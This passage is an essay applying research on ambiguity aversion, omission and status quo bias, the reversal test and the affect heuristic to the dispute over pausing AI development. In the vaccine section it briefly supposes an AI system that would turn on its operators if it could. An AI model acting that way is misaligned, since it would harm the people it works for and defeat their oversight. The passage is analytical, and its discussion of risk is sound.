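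Some of the apparent ambiguity seeking may also come from careless answering. Voorhoeve and colleagues asked people essentially the same question several times, and ambiguity seeking was much more common among those who answered very inconsistently. Ambiguity aversion was about equally common whether people were consistent or not.

Von Gaudecker and colleagues had many answers from each person, so they could separate careless respondents from the rest. They sorted people into four types, each with 20–30% of the sample. One type treated unknown odds much like known ones, another disliked them, a third slightly liked them, and the last chose so erratically that little could be learned from its answers. These attitudes were largely stable over time. In one round, participants also bet on how warm the coming winter would be. Ambiguity aversion carried over fully from the stock market to the weather,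 but likelihood insensitivity carried over less well.

An explanation of the two camps needs a lasting difference between people, and the dislike of unknown odds is one. If some people dislike unknown odds across many fields, they may dislike them in AI too. But a €20 bet on next winter's temperature is very different from a decision about climate policy, and even more different from a decision about a technology that might cause extinction.

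Personal characteristics also don't reliably predict someone's attitude to ambiguity. L'Haridon and colleagues could explain only 3% of the variation between individuals. Dimmock and colleagues found more aversion among men and college graduates, but in the Dutch study the averse type included a high share of women, and the near-neutral type was the most educated of the four. Education is therefore a poor basis for assumptions about Cowen's or Alexander's attitude.

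### A catastrophe that seems unlikely or likely

The fourfold pattern predicts that vague odds should push each camp in the AI debate towards the other's conclusion. The risk-skeptical see catastrophe as an unlikely loss, and people prefer known odds for unlikely losses. They should therefore find a vague chance of around 1% more troubling than a known 1%, which should push them towards restraint. Risk-concerned people who think catastrophe is likely should prefer vague odds to an equally high known chance, because they can hope the true chance is lower. This should make going ahead look less bad to them.

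Suppose one person's evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe and another's supports 90%. If both leave 40% of the weight open, as in the American survey, and lean towards neither the worst case nor the best, they will act as though the chances were 26% and 74%. Likelihood insensitivity would therefore narrow the gap between them from 80 points to 48, making the two camps behave more alike.

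Considering gains instead of losses does not explain the disagreement either. People who are skeptical of AI risk see the benefits of AI as a likely gain, so they should dislike vague odds on them. Strong pessimists see a good outcome as an unlikely gain, so vague odds should appeal to them. Both reactions would again push people away from the views they hold.

The prediction differs for people between the extremes. In the formula from the American survey, people start to prefer known odds of a gain to vague ones when the chance is above about 44%. If a similar threshold applies to losses, extinction would still count as unlikely at Alexander's estimate of 33%, and a dislike of vague odds would add to his caution.

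The pattern could also support going ahead if someone sees restraint as the loss. Someone who shares Barnett's worry that people would die because of a long delay might see death from ageing and disease as a likely loss with fairly well-known odds, and AI as an alternative with vague odds. People who prefer unknown odds on likely losses would find that alternative attractive. This is speculative, because it extends results about small sums of money to questions of life and death. Two people with the same bias could also reach different conclusions because one fears losing what we have and the other fears losing what AI might bring, and the bias doesn't explain why their fears differ.

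### Why people avoid unknown odds

The causes of the dislike also matter, because some may be present in the AI debate and others absent. Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, tested six explanations in five experiments. Only one affected what people chose, namely that people expect others to judge their decision and so pick the option that is easiest to justify. Fox and colleagues describe later experiments by Trautmann and others that support this explanation. The prizes were two DVDs, and only the player knew which one he or she preferred, so observers could not tell whether the player had got the wrong one. Aversion weakened or disappeared under these conditions.

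Yiu (2022) repeated the first of these experiments and extended others in a master's thesis, *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, with 804 Americans recruited online. The reviewing service Peer Community in Registered Reports accepted the plan before any data existed (*Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance*, 2022). Participants again avoided unknown odds, but the effect was modest, at 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Yiu found strong support for two explanations, fear of others' judgment (d = 1.41) and anticipated regret (d = 1.43), and also found support for a third, the suspicion that the vague option is biased against the player. In 1986 only the fear of judgment had an effect. The replication therefore supports the original explanation but doesn't show that it is the only one. Effects as large as those for judgment and regret are rare in psychology,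 and it would be good to see them replicated before relying on them.

If people choose what they can justify, their choice depends on who will judge it. An employee of an AI company may find it hard to defend a delay to colleagues, while a member of an AI safety group may find it hard to defend a launch. The two could care equally about what others think and still favor opposite choices. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

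Chip Heath and Amos Tversky proposed in 1991 that another cause is people's reluctance to bet in fields where they feel incompetent. In one of their studies, which Fox and colleagues summarise, students first predicted the winners of football games and the results in various states of the 1988 presidential election. They could then bet on a prediction or on drawing a winning chip from a bag, with the same chance of success. A student who thought a team had a 70% chance, for example, could bet on the team or on a bag in which 70 of the 100 chips won. Students who knew only one of the two subjects preferred their predictions in that subject to the chips, and the chips to their predictions in the other. They avoided unknown odds only in the subject they didn't feel they understood.

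The students were betting on their own predictions, so their behavior does not necessarily mean that AI developers, who know the technology well, will be readier than outsiders to gamble on it. A feeling of competence should make an optimist readier to go ahead and a pessimist readier to insist on a pause. This may help explain why informed people on both sides are so willing to act on their forecasts, but not why their forecasts differ.

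People may also dislike unknown odds more when they compare them with something more familiar. *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) reports a series of studies in which people showed ambiguity aversion when they judged both a clear bet and a vague one, but the aversion seemed to disappear when they judged only one of the two. Later results are mixed. *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity* (Dolan and Jones) had 93 people value a series of gambles and found no support for the idea, whereas *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* reports support for it in experimental markets. If Fox and Tversky are right, the way someone poses the question about AI could affect the answer. A person who asks only "should we build it?" should be less bothered by the unknown odds than one who compares building it with carrying on as before.

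Other studies suggest that people mind their ignorance less when nobody else knows the answer either. Fox and colleagues describe an experiment by Chow and Sarin in which people could bet on which of two apples had more seeds. They would pay more for the bet while the apples were whole than after someone else had cut them open and counted the seeds, even though they knew equally little in both cases.

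In most versions of Ellsberg's experiment, the experimenter has filled the urn and so knows more than the participants. Refusing a bet with a better-informed person is often sensible, and people may bring this habit into the laboratory. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, removed the informed party. In Zurich, 418 people in 16 sessions each sent one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to the other participants. They could then bet either on a fair coin or on which symbol most of the others had sent, which nobody could know in advance. In 14 of the 16 sessions, bets on the symbols were more popular than bets on the coin. A second experiment gave a similar result with a draw from a virtual urn that the other participants had filled with symbols.

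The usual preference reversed, but this does not prove that people like unknown odds. Participants tended to bet on the symbol they themselves had sent, and they may have thought that others would share their taste. Anyone who gives the heart a 55% chance has a good reason to bet on it rather than on a coin toss. Chen accepts this possibility and concludes that few people, if any, are averse enough to unknown odds for it to matter economically. A slight hunch may overcome whatever aversion they have.

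A more direct comparison found no such effect. In *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?*, Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024) assigned 233 students to urns produced in four ways, including by the experimenter and by another participant. Aversion did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 58 people per group, the study could reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, but not a much smaller one. Chen also cites an experiment by Oechssler and Roomets in which a mechanical device filled the urn and most people still avoided it. Fear of an informed opponent probably explains some of the aversion in some experiments, but not all of it.

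Applied to AI, these findings would mean that people's dislike of the unknown odds depends on who they think knows the answer. If nobody knows how AI will turn out, as both camps say, the odds should bother people less than those of an urn that an experimenter has filled. Members of the public who suspect that AI companies know more than they admit should be more reluctant to accept the odds. This suspicion could be one difference between some risk-concerned people and some risk-skeptical ones, and a survey could measure it.

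Fox and colleagues propose that the kind of uncertainty matters as well. Some uncertainty is about chance, such as how a coin will land. Other uncertainty is about facts that someone could in principle know, such as how many red balls are already in an urn. They compared three bets:

1. Draw a ball of the chosen colour from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls.
2. Draw a ball of the chosen colour from an urn with an unknown mix.
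3. Guess which colour is in the majority in an urn with an unknown mix.

Someone with no reason to favour either colour should give each bet a 50% chance of winning. Yet ambiguity-averse people tended to prefer the first to the second and the second to the third. In the second bet, a player who picks the minority colour can still win through a lucky draw, whereas in the third, a player who guesses wrong always loses, and loses only because of ignorance. Describing a bet's uncertainty as a matter of chance or as something knowable could also make the bet more or less attractive.

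The outcome of AI fits either description. One person may see the safety of a future system as a fact about its design that nobody has discovered yet, while another may see it as a matter of chance. If Fox and colleagues are right, the first person should be more reluctant to go ahead, provided that both feel equally ignorant and give the same probability that the system is safe.

### Unknown odds and attitudes to AI

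No published study appears to measure people's ambiguity attitudes and compare them with their views on AI risk. The nearest evidence concerns a much smaller decision, whether to use an AI shopping assistant. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised basket worth 35 coins. Choosing the AI brought a risk of losing 30 coins later. Some participants knew that the chance of this loss was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

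The reason for the possible loss also varied. In two groups, it came from a leak of personal data that let a seller's algorithm charge a higher price. The data were answers about preferences in one group and age, gender and income in the other. In a neutral group, the loss came from a lottery. When the odds were known, about half of the participants in each group used the AI. When the odds were unknown, 56% used it in the neutral group, 42% when preference data might leak and 34% when demographic data might leak.

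Unknown odds reduced the use of AI only when the loss would follow from a breach of privacy. They did not put people off in the neutral group, where a simple dislike of ambiguity should also have had an effect. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may fear betrayal, since those who faced a possible leak reported much stronger feelings of betrayal than those who faced the lottery. This fits the idea that people avoid unknown odds more when someone else may take advantage of them.

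Alpha-maxmin does not explain why 44% of the neutral group turned down the AI, at least if they cared only about expected winnings. Even in the worst case, a 50% chance of losing 30 coins, the AI's basket was worth 20 coins on average, the same as the standard one. Such people could expect to win at least as much with the AI, however much weight they put on the worst case. Ordinary risk aversion, which makes people avoid gambles even when they know the odds, is a likelier explanation. The 30 coins were worth 60 cents, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would weigh extinction.

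To test this properly, researchers would have to give the same people Ellsberg's bets and questions about AI, including how good or bad they think the results of AI and of a pause could be. If ambiguity aversion matters here, ambiguity-averse people should favour a pause when they think its results are easier to predict than those of going ahead, and oppose it when they think the reverse. A survey that found only that ambiguity-averse people worry more about AI would not show whether they worry because they dislike unknown odds or because they believe the danger is greater.

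## Omission bias, status quo bias and the choice of a default

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, or to prefer risking harm by not acting. *Status quo bias* is the tendency to choose an option more often because it is already in place or was chosen before. Both favour the *default*, the option a person assumes will happen, or should be chosen, unless someone makes a case against it. People disagree about which option is the default for AI, so the same biases could lead them to support opposite policies.

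### When keeping things as they are takes action

The two biases usually favour the same option, because doing nothing usually preserves the status quo. They conflict when things will change unless someone acts. For example, a tenant whose lease is running out has to sign a new one to stay. Status quo bias would make him want to stay, but omission bias would make him put off signing.

In 1992, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested whether people prefer the status quo itself or simply prefer not to act. When participants were told that keeping the status quo required action and giving it up required none, they favoured giving it up. When both options required action, they showed no preference for the status quo. The apparent preference for the status quo was therefore largely a reluctance to act. *Where Do Reference Points Come From?* (Dean, 2022), a set of lecture slides,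 summarises the study as finding only omission bias. That may not hold as a general rule, since *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) cites two later papers as evidence that the two biases operate independently.

In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov varied how good the status quo was and, separately, whether acting or not acting led to the worse outcome. Participants always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that did. When acts and omissions led to the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed. People's reluctance to act may therefore depend on how they expect the action to turn out, which matters for AI because the two camps expect such different results.

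### Recommending the salad dressing

The classic experiments on omission bias come from a 1991 paper by Spranca, Minsk and Baron. In one story, John, a club tennis player, is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. In both endings, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins.

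The 57 participants in the first experiment read all the endings and rated how immoral John's decision was in each. Many gave speaking and staying silent the same rating, so the bias appeared in the average but not in every participant's ratings.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated this experiment with 313 Americans recruited online, having registered their plan in advance. They made one important change. Each person read only one ending of each story, so nobody could compare the action with the omission. In the second story, a woman called Ellen sees a car accident and wants to protect the guilty driver, who lives in her town. She either tells the police that the other driver caused it or tells them nothing. The differences between the groups, with positive figures meaning higher ratings for the action, were as follows:

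| Rating | Tennis player (d) | Eyewitness (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Immorality | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Compensation the victim should get | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Understood the effect on the victim | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Intended the effect on the victim | 0.28 | 0.58 |

The effect clearly replicated. FORRT's replication atlas lists this study as the only replication of the 1991 paper *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* and codes it as successful.

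Whether the effect is a bias is harder to say. Participants thought that the characters who acted had intended the harm more, and it is reasonable to judge someone more harshly for a worse intention. Baron and his colleagues replied that it is better to show everyone all the endings, because that makes it plain that the intention is the same in each. But people who see the endings side by side may guess what the study is about, so each design has a weakness that the other avoids. Ellen's case has a further problem, because her action is a lie to the police, which many people would condemn even if it harmed nobody.

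Psychologists have often explained the preference for inaction by regret, since people expect to regret a bad result more if they caused it by acting. Jamison and colleagues instead found that participants expected slightly more regret from the characters who had stayed silent. But John and Ellen were trying to do harm. People who build or regulate AI systems generally are not, so the studies of parents deciding about vaccines are a closer comparison.

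### Vaccines and missing information

Suppose a disease kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5 in 10,000. Vaccinating halves a child's chance of dying. Ritov and Baron (1990, reprinted as *Reluctance to Vaccinate* in Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012) found that people were reluctant to vaccinate a hypothetical child when the vaccine could kill, even if the disease was much more likely to.

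They were even more reluctant when they learned that only children in a certain "risk group" could die from the vaccine, though no test could show who belonged to it. In the example, the 5 children in 10,000 who die would have a hidden vulnerability, and the vaccine would be harmless to the rest. For a parent who can't find out which group the child belongs to, the chance of death is still 5 in 10,000. The extra reluctance seems to come from knowing that there is a decisive fact they can't learn, much as people in the experiments on unknown odds disliked losing a bet through ignorance more than through bad luck.

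Nobody can yet check many of the decisive facts about AI, such as whether a given system would turn on its operators if it could. Someone who sees building that system as the action is likely to treat this uncertainty as a reason to hold back. But a pause also involves unknown facts, such as which patients would have lived if a cure had come five years sooner, and someone who sees the pause as the action could find that uncertainty just as disturbing.

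Researchers have also tried to test the bias in real decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues mailed 200 surveys about whooping cough vaccination to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against it. Jamison and colleagues cite this study as showing that the laboratory findings extend to parents' actual choices. But the magazine's subscribers may not be typical parents, and some may have had other reasons to distrust the vaccine.

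Connolly and Reb's *Omission bias in vaccination decisions: Where's the "omission"? Where's the "bias"?* challenged the view that parents' reluctance to vaccinate shows a general preference for inaction. As Jamison and colleagues summarise the dispute, some of the objections concern the topic of vaccination. It is a complicated social and moral question, and a person with fixed beliefs about life and death may refuse to consider any option that could kill a child, rather than weighing two risks and favouring the passive one.

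Other objections concern how omission bias was measured. In many studies, participants had to balance numbers, for example by naming the highest vaccine risk they would accept for protection against a disease that kills 10 in 10,000. An answer of 4 in 10,000 would count as omission bias, but the participant might have found the arithmetic hard and chosen a low number to be safe. Connolly and Reb thought it better to ask people only whether they would vaccinate. They also suspected that the bias might disappear if each participant saw only one version of a case.

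Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 that such a difference between designs would be interesting if it were real, but that the bias was unlikely to disappear just because people were aware of it. The 2020 replication supports them on the last objection, because its participants still judged actions more harshly even though each saw only one version. It also avoided vaccines and difficult arithmetic, but its participants judged other people's conduct and made no choices themselves. So there is good evidence that people blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions, but the evidence that this makes them choose a greater danger over a smaller one is more disputed. Explaining why some people want to pause AI and others don't requires the second kind of evidence.

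### Choosing what is already chosen

Samuelson and Zeckhauser named status quo bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave questionnaires to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. One question asked how to invest an inheritance, with up to four options, such as shares in a moderate-risk company or treasury bills. Some students read that they had inherited cash. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the investments, and that changing it would cost next to nothing. For most options in most questions, students chose an option most often when it was already in place and least often when another option was.

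In one question, students had to divide a government budget between research on safer cars and research on safer roads. When all four options were new, 18% chose to give 70% of the money to cars. When that was the current division, 52% chose it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results with two equations, where *N* is the share of people who choose an option when nothing is labelled as the status quo:

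$$\text{share when it is the status quo} = 0.17 + 0.83N$$

$$\text{share when something else is} = 0.83N$$

Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that if two policies would split people evenly in a neutral choice, about 59% choose the one already in force. Being the status quo adds only about two percentage points to an option that 90% of people would choose anyway. The bias was also weaker in people with stronger preferences. If this holds for AI, calling a policy the status quo should sway undecided people more than people like Alexander or Barnett, who have argued their positions at length.

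Samuelson and Zeckhauser did not pay participants for their choices, and only 31 of their 54 comparisons were significant even at the lenient 10% level. But Xiao and colleagues replicated much of the work in two preregistered experiments. The first, with 311 Americans, used the budget question and one about the colour of a car. The second, a year later, repeated both questions with 316 people and added others about investments and job offers from colleges.

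They found support for the bias in three of the four scenarios. It was strongest for the safety budget, where the odds of choosing an option were at least about two and a half times higher when that option was the current division of the budget than when another option was. The evidence was weaker for investments, where several comparisons were not significant on their own.

In the scenario that failed, participants had ordered a wagon in one colour and could still switch to another. The original result for this scenario was not very solid either. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser offered four colours, each was chosen more often when it was the status quo. But when they offered only tan and white, 40% of participants chose tan if they had already ordered tan and 52% if they had ordered white, the reverse of the bias.

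Xiao and colleagues suggest that the bias did not appear because changing the colour costs almost nothing and people know what they will get. A new job may mean moving house and losing friends, and nobody can be sure of liking it. If this plausible explanation is right, some of what the other scenarios measured may be good sense rather than bias. People have usually learned more about what they already have, and someone may have had good reasons for choosing it. Xiao and colleagues doubt that such reasons explain everything, because the 1988 descriptions ruled out the costs of switching and gave no extra information about the status quo. Participants may still have imagined costs that the descriptions left open.

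Outside the laboratory, people with different starting points make different choices. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of car insurance in two neighbouring American states. Drivers in Pennsylvania started with a full right to sue and could give it up for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. Drivers in New Jersey started without the full right and could pay extra for it, and only 20% did. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reports a similar result for Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. When both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price, about 60% of each picked the one they already had, and fewer than 6% of each picked the other group's.

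These cases show how one tendency can split people into two camps. A general preference for what they already had led Pennsylvania drivers to keep the right to sue and New Jersey drivers to go without it. In both studies, a state law or a power company, rather than people's opinions, had determined what they started with.

Defaults have a less dependable effect when they are only preselected answers. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) tried to repeat a well-known 2002 experiment on defaults, using consent to receive health information, and found no default effect, although describing the scenario positively increased consent. They also found no default effect in a version about organ donation, and concluded that default effects depend on framing and context.

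Dinner and colleagues had more success in *Partitioning default effects* (2011), where people chose between cheap, inefficient light bulbs and expensive, efficient ones. They think a default changes which questions people ask themselves about the options, and they could weaken its effect by changing those questions. Yam and Feldman then planned a larger study to separate the influence of the bulbs already installed in the house from that of a preselected answer. Chambers accepted the plan as a registered report in June 2023 (*Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*). Yam and Feldman do not appear to have published the results. A reviewer of the plan, Laurens van Gestel, pointed out that even critics who doubt most "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented) make an exception for defaults.

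### Two defaults for AI

Companies are already building more capable AI systems, and they will go on doing so unless someone stops them. One person may therefore treat continued development as the default and regulation as the intervention. Another may treat the world as it is today as the default, and see each more capable system as an intervention in it. The two biases then work like this:

| | Continued development is the default | Today's world is the default |
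|---|---|---|
| The intervention | Regulating or pausing AI | Building more capable AI |
| Harm that omission bias makes seem worse | Deaths because a pause delayed a cure | Deaths because a new system went wrong |
| What status quo bias protects | The present freedom to develop AI | Life with the AI we have now |
| Policy that both biases favour | Going ahead | Restraint |

Barnett's argument fits the first description, because he treats the deaths during a delay as harm that governments impose. Someone who uses the second description could argue in much the same way that developers impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it.

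A third person may combine the two descriptions. She wants to keep the world as it is but sees that this would take new laws, inspections and perhaps treaties. Status quo bias makes her favour a pause, but omission bias makes her reluctant to impose one. Participants in Ritov and Baron's 1992 study let the status quo change when keeping it took action. If she is like them, she will let development continue. People who dislike where AI is heading may accept it for this reason, without having judged it safe.

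Baron and Ritov found that the difference between how people judge acts and omissions shrinks or reverses for better outcomes. Suppose two people both regard building AI as the action and not building it as the default. The one who expects disaster should judge the developers especially harshly for acting, while the one who expects cures and prosperity should not. The bias would then add to their existing disagreement, even though they share a default.

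How much difference could these biases make? Suppose a person counts harm from intervening *k* times as heavily as equal harm from letting things be. Let *G* be the expected harm of going ahead with AI and *P* the expected harm of a pause, including any benefits lost. A person who treats continued development as the default will want a pause only if *G* is greater than *kP*. One who treats today's world as the default will want a pause whenever *kG* is greater than *P*. They disagree when

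$$\frac{P}{k} < G < kP$$

With a *k* of 1.5, they disagree only if going ahead is between two-thirds and one and a half times as harmful as pausing. The 1.5 is invented, because the experiments measured blame ratings and shares of choices, which can't be converted into a value for *k*. But unless the true value is very large, the choice of default can divide only people who think the two options are fairly close in harm. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 33% and someone who puts it at 1% differ by a factor of 33 before either bias has any effect. Like ambiguity aversion, neither bias by itself changes anyone's estimate of how likely extinction is.

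### What decides which default a person has?

This explanation is circular if a person's conclusion is the only evidence of their default. For example, if we infer only from Barnett's opposition to a pause that he treats continued development as the default, that default can't explain his opposition. In Pennsylvania and New Jersey, anyone could find out which default drivers had by reading the law. But Cowen and Alexander live in the same country at the same time, with the same AI systems, and differ only in how they describe their situation.

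The facts are consistent with calling either AI development or its regulation the intervention. If legislators do nothing, development continues, which makes regulation look like the intervention. But if developers do nothing, nobody trains another model. Someone who calls continued development "what happens if nobody intervenes" is treating the developers' work as part of the background and the legislators' work as a choice.

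A person's job might determine which choice they see as the action and which as the default. A minister decides whether to sign a regulation and an engineer decides whether to start a training run, so each could see their own decision as the action. Omission bias would then make ministers slow to regulate, which seems realistic, but it would also make engineers slow to train new models. That seems unrealistic, probably because engineers in an AI company come to see the next model as routine and stopping as the unusual step. Researchers can still use occupation to test the idea, since they can record it without asking for an opinion about AI, but they have to make their prediction before they see the answers.

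People may also differ in the reference point they generally compare outcomes with. In *Reference Point Formation*, Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues gave people risky choices in an abstract task and tested which reference point best described their behaviour. The most common was the status quo payment, followed by the amount the experimenter said they could expect to earn, and then the average their peers were expected to earn. If such differences persist outside the laboratory, people who compare outcomes with what they have now might see today's world as the default for AI, while people who compare them with what they have been told to expect might see further progress as the default and a pause as a loss. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it by measuring each person's reference point in a task about money, separately from their conclusions about AI, and checking whether it predicts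 their view of a pause.

Another check is whether people apply the same default in other fields. Barnett's objection that caution requires coercion applies equally to new drugs, nuclear power and gene editing. Someone who puts the burden of proof on regulators in all these fields probably had that default before thinking about AI, while someone who does so only for AI may have chosen it to suit their conclusion. The same is true of someone who demands proof of safety only from AI companies, unless they can say what makes AI different.

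Researchers could also assign the default themselves, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did. Half the participants, chosen at random, would read that governments currently let companies build more capable systems, and that they could keep this policy or end it. The other half would read that AI is currently at a certain level, and that society could keep it there or go further. If the first group favoured going ahead more than the second did, the description would have caused the difference, which would show that these biases can affect opinions about AI. The experiment would not explain why people who have read no such description prefer one default to the other.

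### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias and applied it to judgements about human intelligence. Many people think that safely making everyone more intelligent would have bad results overall. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether making everyone a little less intelligent would be good. Most would say no, so they seem to believe that human intelligence is already at the best level, and that any small change, up or down, would make things worse. That is possible, but few of the values a quantity can take are best in this sense, and it would be quite a coincidence if the present one were among them. People who reject both changes therefore need to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we should suspect status quo bias.

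A person can pass the test without favouring change in the direction the critic wants. Bostrom and Ord mention the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over their children. He seems to think parents already have too much control, so he may pass.

For AI, who the test flags for possible status quo bias depends on the quantity chosen. If the quantity is the capability of the best systems, someone who wants to halt development at today's level is defending the present value, and we can ask whether they would like AI to be less capable than it is now. If they would go back to the systems of five years ago, they pass the test. But if they think that today's systems do more good than harm and that slightly better ones would do more harm than good, they need to explain why the balance would change so close to the present level.

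When the test is applied to the strictness of regulation, the person defending the present value is the one who would leave the rules as they are. Someone who opposes stricter rules can be asked whether they would prefer looser ones. Barnett favours speeding AI up, so he would accept some changes and is not simply attached to the present pace. Someone who finds the current rules exactly right needs to explain how they came to be so, since legislators wrote most of them before today's systems existed. The test is therefore useful against people in both camps who haven't thought their position through, but it can't determine which quantity to examine.

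Bostrom and Ord also describe a *double reversal test*, which uses "status quo" to mean both the present level of something and whatever results if nobody intervenes. They imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that a permanent gene therapy can exactly offset the loss. Surely people should take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were originally. Adding new poison to prevent this would be absurd. If the rise in intelligence is welcome then, it should also be welcome now, when there has never been any poison.

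A similar story about AI might begin with a shortage of computer chips that is about to make AI systems less capable. Engineers make up for it by finding a more efficient method. Later the shortage ends, and AI will become more capable than it is today unless someone limits the supply of chips. Many people would find such a limit absurd, but someone who fears more capable systems could favour it without embarrassment, whereas hardly anyone could favour poisoning the water. The argument depends on everybody finding the last step absurd, so it has much less force when applied to AI.

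The story also works in the other direction. Suppose AI companies are about to become careless, and a new law makes up for it, so that the overall level of precaution stays the same. If the companies later become careful again while the law is still in place, there will be more precaution than at the beginning. Anyone who would then keep the law, rather than repeal it to bring precaution back down, has a reason to want more precaution today. A committed opponent of regulation would repeal it and could cite the cost of complying.

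### Costs of change and steps that cannot be undone

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes meet the challenge and justify favouring the present state, because the disruption of changing it may outweigh the benefit. They give the example of the metric system, which few people doubt is better than American units, though it is unclear whether the United States should switch. Both camps in the AI debate can make this kind of argument. Going back to less capable systems would disrupt everyone who has come to rely on the present ones, so a person can oppose going back without thinking that today's level is ideal. A pause would take work to enforce and would interrupt research.

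They also mention in a footnote that the test is less informative about very large changes. It would be a coincidence if tiny steps in both directions made things worse, but much less of a coincidence if very large steps did. A person can therefore welcome next year's slightly better model and still oppose machines far more intelligent than any human. People skeptical of the risk might answer that the large change will come as a series of small ones, each of which passes the test. That answer works only if people can stop when a step turns out badly.

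Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way of meeting the burden of proof, and that their reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. He also thinks the test needs modifying and that they should have been clearer about what the burden is.

Bostrom and Ord argue that an unpredictable change may turn out better than expected as well as worse, so uncertainty favours the present state only if the possible losses exceed the possible gains when both are weighted by their probability. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are, which would bring literature and music that the tribe could never have foreseen. The comparison suits human enhancement better than AI, because the tribe's members would have become more intelligent themselves, whereas in the case that worries Alexander they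 would have had to live alongside more intelligent creatures.

Their rule also leaves out the possibility of waiting to learn more, which is valuable when a mistake can't be undone. In an invented example, success with AI is worth 100, catastrophe is worth −300, and the chance of catastrophe is 25%. Doing without the technology is worth 0, and going ahead now is worth

$$0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times (-300) = 0$$

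By the rule, uncertainty gives no reason to favour either. But suppose that a delay costs 10 and researchers use it to find out for certain whether the technology is safe. Society then goes ahead only if it is, and waiting is worth

$$0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 0 - 10 = 65$$

A preference for waiting would not be a bias here, as long as the harm is permanent and researchers learn something from the delay. If the first failure would be mild and people could correct it at a loss of 20, going ahead now would be worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 20 = 70, and there would be no reason to wait. If researchers learned nothing from the delay, waiting would just lose 10.

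Risk skeptics can also point to an irreversible loss, namely the deaths that occur during a delay. If those deaths raise the harm of waiting from 10 to 80, waiting is worth −5, and going ahead at once is slightly better. People who disagree about a pause may therefore both be right that the other's policy does permanent harm. They disagree about how likely and how great each harm is, and about how much researchers will learn in the meantime.

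## Affect, availability and what comes to mind

Unlike omission bias and status quo bias, feelings and vivid examples can change people's estimate of how dangerous AI is. People use the *affect heuristic* when they judge a thing's risks and benefits from an overall good or bad feeling about it. They use the *availability heuristic* when they judge how likely something is by how easily examples or scenarios come to mind. Two people who admit the same ignorance about AI may still feel differently about it and picture different futures, so either heuristic could contribute to their disagreement.

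### One feeling behind two judgements

When people rate a list of technologies, they usually see the beneficial ones, such as vaccines, as low in risk, and the less beneficial ones, such as food additives, as high in risk. Yet a technology's risks and benefits are separate matters. Among the technologies a society allows, they should if anything rise together, because people tend to ban whatever is both dangerous and useless. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people derive both ratings from a general feeling about the technology.

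In their first experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power. About half had as long as they liked, and the rest had 5.2 seconds for each rating. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen the link between the two ratings, because hurried people have less chance to weigh pros and cons and so rely more on feeling. As they predicted, the correlation between risk and benefit among students rating the same item was stronger under time pressure, averaging −0.37 compared with −0.12 without it. (A correlation of −1 would mean the ratings moved in exactly opposite directions, and 0 would mean they showed no such pattern.) The gap was widest for alcohol, at −0.71 against 0.07. Comparing each student's ratings across items gave a smaller gap,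 −0.45 against −0.33, which was only borderline significant.

The next experiment tested whether changing one judgement would change the other. At the University of Oregon, 213 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. After reading that nuclear power has a good safety record, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not discussed benefits. But a text shifted an individual student's rating of the risks or benefits it described in the intended direction only about half the time. When it did, the student's other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

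Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people, half of them American and half British. They registered their plans in advance. The average changes, in points on the same scale, were as follows:

| Message of the text | Predicted change in the other rating | Average change in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
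| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

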